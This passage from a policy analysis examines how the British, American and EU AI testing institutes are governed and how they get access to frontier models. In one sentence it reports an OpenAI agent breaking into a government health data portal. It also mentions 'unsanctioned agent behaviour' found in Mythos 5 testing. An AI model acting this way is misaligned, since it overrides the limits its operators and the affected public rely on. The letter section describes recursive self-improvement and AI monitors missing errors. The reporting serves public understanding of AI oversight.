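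Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, said the decision would waste valuable time, and industry estimates reported by Raconteur put the loss at up to six months. Donna Phillips of the Royal Statistical Society called Narayan's promotion a positive sign but feared a loss of momentum on AI regulation, according to Computer Weekly.

Not all of this applies to UK AISI. Dunlop writes about DSIT as a whole and does not mention the institute, which appears to have moved intact while ministers divided other functions between departments. Hogarth's warning about departing civil servants is more worrying. He still chairs the institute and knows its staff. Many of them are specialists who could earn more in a private company, and if a dozen left, Britain would have less to offer the network, whatever its budget.

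One small sign of disruption is the institute's handling of a July request from the Commons Business and Trade Committee to meet for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. Nobody confirmed the request for almost two months, and the institute then proposed a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that public institutions should not treat Parliament like this. The delay fell in the first weeks after the transfer, which may explain it, but so could August holidays or neglect. Whatever the cause, an institute with a direct line to the prime minister was slow to answer Parliament, which is also supposed to hold it to account.

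### The letter of 29 November 2026

The clearest example of the new relationship is a four-page letter that the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent to Burnham on 29 November 2026. It was about the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI. If this continued until systems could improve themselves without people, known as recursive self-improvement, changes that used to take years might happen much faster.

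The directors drew on three years of the institute's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that Claude models did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It also reports that the average OpenAI researcher managed AI agents whose daily output equalled almost six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet seen a fully autonomous process for developing new models.

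The directors argued that even partial automation is dangerous. AI systems may soon write more code and run more experiments than people can check. Companies would then have to leave some of the checking to other AI systems, and an error those systems missed could affect the next generation of models. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* includes a warning that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun. The directors also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

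The directors also said that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. This affects the institute's own method, because an institute that tests models shortly before release would learn about the most important capabilities late or not at all. The directors said they would publish draft voluntary standards within weeks on monitoring advanced models, being open about automated research and managing risks.

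They did not claim to know when development would speed up or by how much. Shortages of computing power and training data could slow it down, as could AI systems' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures were the developers' own estimates, which the institute could not fully check. This matters because an institute without legal powers has to rely on the companies for much of the evidence about them.

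Burnham cited the letter the next day before the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the Commons committees question the prime minister. He read out the directors' conclusion that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, along with their qualification that they "remain highly uncertain". In a statement his office released afterwards, he omitted the qualification and said the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point".

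He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and set out principles for an agreement he wants from the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The institute's letter, which his office published the same afternoon, gave these plans scientific backing. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the directors dated their letter. A recent cyber-attack on the work and pensions ministry, which he thought AI had probably assisted, had made the subject urgent.

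The institute clearly has influence, since its directors' words reached Parliament within a day and the prime minister based much of his case on them. It is less clear whether the transfer produced it. Burnham told the committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had risen in importance since he took office in July. A prime minister facing the same events would probably have wanted a briefing from the institute even if it were still part of DSIT, and until September Leung could have given one in person.

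The letter is mixed evidence of the directors' independence. They criticised the secrecy of companies whose goodwill they depend on, and they published their doubts along with their warnings. But their message suited a prime minister who wanted to lead an international effort on AI safety, and he chose when the public would see it. A letter that embarrassed him, for example by concluding that his government had been too slow to act, would be a better test. Nobody outside government can know whether such a letter exists, because the directors have no legal duty to publish their advice.

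Their role has also widened. When the institute released its first report on trends in advanced AI in December 2025, it was still in DSIT, and the department stressed in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations". Less than a year later the directors were publicly warning the prime minister and drafting standards for companies to follow. The evidence had also become more alarming. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. Scientists who see such a trend may feel they have to speak up. Still, other members may find it harder to treat the British institute as a neutral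 coordinator if it also helps make the case for its prime minister's foreign policy.

### Delivery before and after the move

The AI Security Institute was already productive under DSIT before July 2026, and the department was not holding it back from working with other countries. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that in April the institute was the only body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model for a safety evaluation, and that it published its findings within a week. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told reporters that other governments wanted to learn from this, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She announced that best practice on evaluation would follow in July, and the network completed its guidance that month. In May and June the institute also deepened its partnership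 with its Australian counterpart, released more of its testing software and published a joint statement with Germany.

The institute's work has continued since the move. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told LBC in September that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The partnership with Canada was also renewed in the months after the move. On 30 November Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries, though it may not have provided any yet.

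The lack of a joint exercise since the move is not evidence against the Cabinet Office, because the network had already gone a year without one while the institute was in DSIT. Even when members were most active, exercises were three to five months apart, so little can be inferred from the lack of one in the four months between the transfer and the letter.

It is also too early to judge the critics' main predictions. Leung's change of role does not confirm Hogarth's warning about departures, since she left her full-time posts for personal reasons and kept a role at the institute. A count of technical staff in mid-2027 would be better evidence. It will take time to hire researchers and run tests with the new money, and Times Higher Education's *DSIT's demise need not be a disaster* notes that Whitehall mergers take years to settle.

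The new standards may provide the first real evidence of how the move affects the institute's part in international testing. The Prime Minister's Office promised that the institute would publish details of "new international standards" before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, whereas the directors had described voluntary standards for the industry. The institute's technical work now has a deadline tied to the prime minister's diplomatic calendar, which is a documented effect of its reporting line. The announcement does not mention the network, whose members plan further guidance. The deadline could speed up shared work that has no timetable if the British staff draft the standards with the other institutes. If they draft them alone, they will have less time for the network, and its members may end up with two sets of advice on how to test the same models.

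## The United States institute between a standards agency and the White House

Unlike the British institute, the American one has had the same parent agency since 2023, through three names, two presidents and at least three heads. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. The changes of 2025 therefore came from new people, while the chain of command stayed the same. In 2026 the chain of command began to shift towards the White House.

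### Founded to work with other countries

The Commerce Department created the institute in November 2023 to support new tasks given to the department by President Biden's executive order on AI, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). Formally, the institute answered through NIST to the commerce secretary and then to the president. The secretary, Gina Raimondo, was more closely involved than this suggests. In February 2024 she introduced the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, and its chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. The next day she announced a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations to support the institute's work.

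Raimondo released the institute's strategy in May, as the Seoul summit opened. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Strategic Vision for Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (AISI)* lists three goals: advancing the science of AI safety, demonstrating safe practices and supporting global coordination. The institute's remit covered risks to public safety and individual rights as well as national security, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* records that she also announced plans that day for a global network of institutes and a meeting in the San Francisco area, where the institute had recently established itself.

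The network was thus partly an American cabinet secretary's project. She could invite other governments to join, which the head of a unit inside NIST could hardly have done alone. But the network could also lose her as its American sponsor at the next election, as it did six months later.

### The mandate of 2025

After returning to office in January 2025, Trump repealed Biden's order, which had been the original basis for the institute's work. At the end of May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the institute had narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, and would soon get a new name that still contained the word "safety". Five days later Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He did so "under the direction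 of President Trump", according to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The institute remained part of NIST.

FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reports that Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute, however, had never had the power to limit anyone. At a reception the same day, he described the new centre as somewhere "people voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards", according to Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), which was also true of the old institute.

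The institute's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists the mandate's six points, with updated terms. Three continue earlier work: writing guidelines, testing models under voluntary agreements with developers, and coordinating with other agencies. The tests are to focus on "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyber-attacks and biological or chemical weapons. Individual rights, which were part of the founding remit, are not on the list.

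The other three points concern foreign countries. The institute must compare American systems with adversaries' systems and assess the state of international competition. It must look for backdoors and hidden foreign influence in adversaries' systems. It must also represent American interests abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and work with NIST staff to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards.

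The new mandate doesn't mention allies, partner institutes or the network, although global coordination was one of the institute's three goals in 2024. The mandate mentions foreign governments only as possible sources of unwelcome regulation.

This could make joint testing awkward, especially with the European AI Office, which both regulates American companies' models and runs tests in the network. An American official with a duty to resist burdensome foreign rules might hesitate to help develop a test that the Office could later use to enforce them. But the official could also argue that a common test would save American companies from taking a different one in every country. The mandate supports either position, so much depends on which one the commerce secretary prefers.

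The aim of dominating standards can also be a reason to take part, because a government that wants other countries to adopt its methods has to be present where they discuss them. The institute hosted the network's San Diego meeting six months after receiving this mandate, and the network designed its 2026 guidance to complement a NIST document. NIST describes its work on standards for AI agents using the milder phrase "U.S. leadership in international standards bodies", which other members may find easier to accept.

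Observers in 2025 mostly saw little change in the institute. FedScoop wrote that its main role was "more or less the same", and Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". This was a reasonable view of its testing of American models, but its foreign partners lost more, because working with them was no longer an official goal.

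### The testing agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these build on earlier partnerships, "which have been renegotiated" to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, identifies the renegotiated partnerships as those that Anthropic and OpenAI made with the institute in August 2024.

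NIST did not say which terms had changed. Still, the institute revised its agreements with two companies to match the secretary's directives, which is good evidence that the reporting line mattered. No comparable evidence is on record for the institute's absence from the July 2025 joint exercise.

Developers often give the institute versions of their models with weakened or removed safeguards, so that testers can measure what a model can do rather than how often it refuses. Experts from other agencies can take part in the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group the institute convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which gives American testers access to secret information about weapons and cyber-attacks but probably makes the results harder to share with partners abroad.

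By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. NIST gives no starting date for this count, so it may include tests from the Biden years, and NIST doesn't separate brief checks from long studies. Still, the count shows that the institute was busy and had wide access to companies' models, so its absence from the joint exercise wasn't part of a general retreat from testing.

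This testing is formally voluntary, but the institute's parent, the Commerce Department, has other powers over the same companies. In June 2026 the department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, after a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon (Financial Express, 2026). There is no indication that the restrictions were related to the institute's tests, but a company may find it harder to refuse testing by a department that can restrict its exports. UK AISI also relies on goodwill, but it is not part of a department with that power.

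Trump also signed an executive order in June that asked companies to submit new models to the government before release, according to Outlook India's *How Sean Cairncross Fell Out Of Favour*. Submission was also voluntary. The order made pre-release testing White House policy, which gave the White House a stronger interest in who ran the institute.

### From CAISI to CAISSI

The third name followed from an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order, published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" on their websites and in other official documents that are not laws. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump objected to the word "artificial" because the technology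 is "very powerful".

NIST's long-standing topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by the next day. The institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) within the following two weeks, since Reuters was using that name by 12 October. The order doesn't mention the institute and cannot fully explain the new name. Replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced a Center for SI Standards and Innovation, but the new name also puts innovation ahead of standards. There appears to be no public notice that explains why.

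The institute's subject stayed the same under its new name. The order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI, at least until Congress or the president adopts another, whereas researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one came without a new mandate, so other members of the network have little reason to draw conclusions from it.

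### Who is in charge

The institute's leadership has been much less stable than its mandate. Chris Fall, who served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, became director in April 2026 and resigned about three months later. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure without giving a reason. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over as acting director. According to Financial Express, Raman already led the Commerce Department office that oversees the institute.

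Raman therefore supervises an institute that he also runs. This may speed up decisions, but it removes a layer of review. He also has another job, and he holds this one only until the department finds a permanent director. Counterparts in other countries may be reluctant to plan a year of joint work with someone who could leave in a few months.

The White House appears to have helped run the institute even before Fall left. On 12 October 2026, Reuters, in a story carried by CNA, relayed a report by the news website The Information, which cited a senior Commerce Department official. The official said Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the institute about six months earlier. They were Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director. If the timing is right, Fall had two extra managers from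 roughly the month he started. This might help explain his resignation, but neither he nor the department has said so publicly.

A White House official also told The Information that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the institute's leadership closer to the people who decide AI policy. The Commerce Department's account is that Lutnick asked the White House to get involved, while the White House's is that it had to intervene. Each account comes from a single anonymous official and reflects well on that official's side.

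The plan concerned only three people at the institute, whom the report did not name. If it went ahead, the institute's leaders would answer to the White House while its staff, budget and laboratories stayed with NIST. A NIST scientist who wanted to join a joint exercise might then need approval from both.

It is not publicly known whether the three officials moved. NIST still listed the institute as its own in late November, which fits either outcome. Cairncross, one of the two men they were to report to, left on 19 November, and Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, replaced him, according to IT Brew's *Changes in the White House and throughout the sector*. Trump told reporters he hadn't thought Cairncross "good enough", while a person close to Cairncross insisted he had resigned. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall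 Street Journal report, adds that Cairncross had clashed with colleagues and industry officials over how to increase oversight of leading models without burdensome rules. It is unclear whether Davies has inherited his reported role at the institute.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is another new figure above, or perhaps beside, the institute. On 4 October Trump put him in charge of a Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The other leaders Trump named were the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. None of those named came from the Commerce Department. The group was to report to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, whom Stephen Miller has since replaced.

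The force has 120 days to make recommendations, or until about the beginning of February 2027. Its work covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and the way companies report hacks, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Much of this overlaps with the institute's mandate. Clayton's task is to coordinate federal AI efforts, but none of the announcements gives him authority over the institute. As an intelligence chief who advises the president on AI standards, he will probably still influence what it does.

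AI companies also have a new role in setting standards. Six of them signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, agreeing to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for safety, and to let external firms audit their controls. CBS News's account of the accord mentions no role for the institute. If these meetings produce the standards that the companies follow, the institute will have less to offer its partners abroad, even if its own tests are excellent.

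### Money, publication and promises abroad

The institute's budget, about $10 million a year according to the Associated Press, is small for its tasks. The budget probably understates the American capacity for testing, since the institute can call on experts from defence, energy and other agencies. It also has the consortium, which had grown from about 200 members to about 280 by May 2026, when it dropped "safety" from its name. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* points out that NIST has published no record of what the consortium has achieved, so it is unclear how much the members' help is worth.

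Congress has the final say over the institute's funding, and Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027. They may want to increase the funding, because they have criticised the administration as slow to explain a recent series of computer outages and too deferential to technology companies. But Congress can't easily force the administration to spend the money on joint tests with foreign institutes.

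The institute's publications also fit its mandate. NIST lists an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the institute's web page features an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese company, Z.ai. The results of most of the 40 or more evaluations are much harder to find. The mandate's emphasis on adversaries may explain this, but a simpler possible reason is that anyone can download GLM-5.2 and test it without permission, whereas the developer of an unreleased American model will usually want its results kept private, a problem British testers also face.

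The same NIST list includes a pre-deployment evaluation that the American and British institutes conducted together before either dropped "Safety" from its name. They cooperated more closely than the network has in its own exercises, because the model was not yet on sale. By contrast, the partners that NIST names in its May 2026 release are all American companies and agencies. The institute could still be working with foreign testers in private, but it no longer publicizes this.

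The institute has never had much authority of its own to make promises to other governments. Raimondo announced the plan for the network, and the institute helped to carry it out. Axios reported that the institute did not attend the Paris AI summit in early 2025, even though its partners released a joint test there. Its scientists had good reason to go, so the decision probably came from higher up. In September 2026 the White House itself reportedly asked two developers to hold back models from British testers. Foreign governments may now be unsure whether to approach Raman, Lutnick, Kratsios or Clayton, and an agreement with one of them may not bind the others.

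### President, reporting line or budget

The change of president best explains the institute's new direction in 2025. The same institute, in the same agency, helped found the network under Biden and then received a duty to resist foreign regulation under Trump, so being inside a standards agency evidently did not commit it to either policy. Trump wrote in September 2026 that a "STRONG AND SMART" president was the only guardrail AI needs (WSOC-TV, 2026), and this view would have affected any institute that answers to him.

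The change was quick because the institute answered to Lutnick, who could rename it, rewrite its mandate and have its agreements renegotiated without asking Congress. If a law had set out the institute's tasks, as some in Congress have proposed, the administration would have had to get Congress to amend it or find a way round it. Kyle had the same freedom in Britain and dropped "safety" from his institute's name four months before Lutnick did, so the turn from safety to security was not only Trump's doing. But Britain, unlike the United States, kept taking part in joint tests afterwards.

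The institute's budget was the same under Biden, so it explains the size of the American contribution better than its direction. But budget and mandate can reinforce each other. An institute with a small budget, many domestic tasks and no instruction to work with partners will probably cut joint tests first. If Congress doubled the budget and the institute still stayed out of joint tests, the cause would more likely be its mandate or its superiors.

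The White House plan would test the effect of the reporting line better than anything that happened in 2025, because the president would stay the same. According to the official who described the plan, the institute's place in the Commerce Department was itself causing problems, whoever was president. If the officials moved, their institute might gain better information and access to people who can make agreements with other governments. It would also depend more on a White House where a co-manager and a chief of staff have left within weeks of each other. The Commerce Department had not offered much stability either, as Fall's resignation showed. The network's next joint exercise would show whether the Americans take part under the new arrangement, but the members have not announced one, and Clayton's group may recommend another arrangement before they do.

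## The American request to hold new models back from British testers

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their new models to UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. It reportedly dropped the request in October. One member's government had interrupted another member's testing, but nobody broke a promise, because UK AISI got its models from companies and not from its American counterpart.

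### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners on 1 September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic added that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

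About a week later the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not tested the model before its release, although comparable American organisations had received it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times called it the first time any developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. That broader claim is doubtful, because the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* cites earlier reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give UK AISI the early access it requested. Still, as recently as June a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to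 both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release (transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Some officials in Whitehall suspected that Anthropic had acted at Washington's request, according to an unnamed British source in the Financial Times, as summarised in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Nobody had confirmed this at the time. British worry about losing access to the newest models predated Mythos 5.1. The same summary mentions an August report that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks.

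De Zoete, the institute's director, addressed the matter that month in a letter to a parliamentary committee. It was probably the Business and Trade Committee, whose chair, Byrne, had given him until 15 September to reply to a request for a meeting. De Zoete disclosed in the letter that no organisation outside the United States had the model, so Anthropic was apparently withholding it from all foreign organisations, not just the British institute. Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, only the older Mythos 5.

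De Zoete also reassured the MPs that the institute still received some of the world's most capable models early, citing GPT-6 Astra. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him as saying that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". Astra was a good example, but it was OpenAI's model. Trust between the institute and Anthropic had not been enough for the institute to get Mythos 5.1.

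### From the request to the reported reversal

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Burnham met Trump in New York the same day. On the trip, Burnham promoted UK AISI and called for a "single set of global principles and standards". Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. On 23 September Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June.

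Politico reported the White House's request on 24 September. Its sources were an unnamed person familiar with the matter and an unnamed senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House.

A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, also anonymously. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply. The British government neither confirmed nor denied the request publicly, but said that the institute "continues to work closely" with the US government and both companies.

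The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. It credited lobbying by Narayan, the British AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Reuters got no immediate response from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic, according to its story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

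On 12 October, Narayan said on the record that the institute's scientists were "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". This is the firmest evidence that British testing was continuing, but it does not show that the hold had ended, because the reported request concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic. Argon is a Google model, and Narayan did not name the others. When journalists asked about access, he offered a prediction, saying he was "very confident" that the institute "will be able to test" the latest generation.

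The Indian Express points out that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Their silence proves little, because Narayan had told an MP in January 2026 that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The government does make exceptions when it has good news, as it did with Astra in September.

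The length of the interruption is also uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri give 17 days, which is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. Nobody has published the date of the request or of the reversal, so the interruption could have been longer or shorter. Without the date of the request, it is also hard to explain what happened to Mythos 5.1. LBC writes that the request led Anthropic to withhold that model, but Anthropic released it more than three weeks before the request became public. LBC's order of events is plausible, given that Anthropic was coordinating access with the government, but no named official or company has confirmed it.

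### A request without a published legal basis

None of these accounts mentions a law requiring the companies to comply. By contrast, the administration had issued a binding order against Anthropic three months earlier. On 12 June the Commerce Department directed the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down worldwide within hours. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office, the department cited an undisclosed security concern, which later turned out to be a narrow way of bypassing the models' safeguards. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

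Even that order had an uncertain legal basis. Export-control experts told Dawn that developers generally provide models by remote access, which the export rules do not control. Anthropic complied but objected. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

The National Cyber Director's office had already made a softer request at home in June, when it and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), citing one unnamed source, calls this the first such request before a model's release. In his June order on voluntary submission, Trump asked for models 30 days before their broader release and ruled out turning the process into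 a licensing regime, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

By August the US government was deciding which organisations could join the companies' early-access programmes for their strongest models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, which relays a CNBC report. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. The administration did not publish its security framework. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that organisations from both left and right asked for its release in September.

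A company that received the September request would therefore have known that the same government could shut down its models within hours, but not what rules governed such a shutdown. A request may then work almost as well as an order. It also leaves much less of a record, since there is no directive for a court to review or an ally to protest.

The senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. The official explained, "Because they're American companies," and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, but Bloomberg described the request as a change of policy. Both could be right if American agencies had finished their earlier reviews quickly enough for British testers not to notice a delay. There is no public record of whether the agencies had finished reviewing Astra before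 UK AISI tested it.

### What the 2024 memorandum covered

The British and American institutes announced a memorandum of understanding on 2 April 2024. They agreed to test advanced models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange experts, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. The commitment to share access went further than anything the network's founders promised later that year.

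The memorandum had practical results. The AI Safety Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* records that the two institutes had begun joint testing. When the American institute signed its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, NIST announced that the institute planned to give the companies feedback "in close collaboration with" its British partner. After both institutes changed their names, they still worked with the two companies on weaknesses in the models' safeguards. For this work, the companies gave the AI Security Institute details of those safeguards and tools that were not public.

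However, neither institute can share a model without the developer's agreement, and in practice each deals with the companies directly. Microsoft, for example, made separate agreements with the two institutes in May 2026, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. It is not publicly known whether the American institute's renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI let it show a model to a foreign partner.

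The White House could interrupt British testing without anyone breaking the memorandum because neither the National Cyber Director's office nor the companies were parties to it. The companies had given UK AISI access voluntarily. There is no sign that the American institute refused a British request to share a model, but even if it had, the memorandum would have given Britain no legal remedy.

The memorandum could still have helped. If the American institute was testing the new models in those weeks, it could have made the testing joint by inviting British staff to take part. No account of the dispute mentions an invitation. The two institutes may have talked privately, but according to the public record, a minister rather than a partner institute got the request lifted.

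Britain also had little to bargain with, because it has no major AI developer of its own and so could not hold back comparable models in return. Narayan acknowledged this when he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A British law compelling companies to share their models would solve only part of the problem, because a developer could then face a British legal demand and a contrary American request. Other members that depend on American companies' goodwill have the same weakness, and most have less influence in Washington than Britain does.

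### Security review, political override or short delay

A government understandably wants to examine powerful models from its own companies before foreign governments do. Mythos 5.1 was built partly for cybersecurity work, and AI agents had recently broken into real computer systems. The National Cyber Director's office had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in the United States too, which suggests that it was not singling out Britain.

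The security argument is weaker for the models launched on 22 September. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) interprets the request as covering them. They were already on the market when the story appeared, so British testers could have used them as ordinary customers. If the request did cover them, it could have protected only the special versions with fewer safeguards that developers sometimes give to testers. Delaying British tests could also delay news of problems that an American reviewer would want to hear about early. UK AISI, for example, had recently published findings about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" with Mythos 5.

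The evidence that the White House overrode a technical partnership is mostly about who took part in the decisions. A White House office made the request and a British minister reportedly got it lifted, while the American institute does not appear in accounts of either decision. But nobody has reported that the institute's scientists objected. Sean Cairncross, who ran the White House office that made the request, had reportedly been helping to manage the institute since the spring, so it may not have had a separate position to override.

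Another possibility is that this was a short delay with no lasting effect. UK AISI had tested Astra just before the dispute and was testing Argon by 12 October. But it was the second interruption in four months. The June directive had also shut out cyber defenders from partner countries, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described American policy as "flip-flopping". Short interruptions matter a good deal for pre-deployment evaluation because it must be finished before launch. If a developer shares a model three weeks before launch, a 17-day hold leaves the testers four days.

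These explanations are compatible. The security motive was probably genuine, because the same office had already restricted a model at home. But that does little to reassure a partner who learns of the decision from a newspaper or a developer, and the memorandum gave UK AISI no right to be notified or consulted. The lack of that right is a more lasting problem for the network than the 17 days.

The text and date of the request would settle much of the disagreement by showing whether it applied to every foreign government and whether it came before the release of Mythos 5.1. It would also help to know whether American agencies had finished their reviews by 11 October. If they had, the hold ended because the reviews were complete, and Narayan's lobbying may have made little difference; otherwise, the White House changed its mind for political reasons. Correspondence between the White House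 and the American institute could show whether anyone there argued for the British.

The administration is unlikely to publish any of this soon, but developers' safety reports are another possible source. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on independent external testing. Similar sections in the reports on the next few OpenAI and Anthropic models could show whether UK AISI tested those models before release, for how long and with which safeguards removed. If several reports in a row don't mention the institute, it will be hard to call the dispute a short delay.

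## The European Commission's AI Office, an evaluator inside a regulator

Developers voluntarily give British and American testers access to unreleased models. The European Commission's AI Office can order a developer to give it access to a model and fine the developer for refusing. The Office has had this power only since 2 August 2026, a year after the last joint test. The power should let the Office learn more than its partners can about the models on sale in Europe, but EU law restricts what it may share with those partners.

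### Who directs the Office

The AI Office is legally a "function" of the Commission, the EU's executive, rather than a separate agency, and every reference to the Office in the AI Act counts as a reference to the Commission. This definition appears alongside *Article 92* in the online edition of the Act published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, security and democracy, is in charge of the Office. A fine or an order to a developer is legally the Commission's decision, so the Office has no powers it could use against its superiors' wishes.

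The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments. The European Parliament can question Virkkunen about the Office, but to dismiss her it would have to force the whole Commission to resign, which takes a two-thirds majority.

Parliament and the national governments have more control over the money, because they adopt the EU budget together. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office's enforcement work, which depend on the 2027 budget, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

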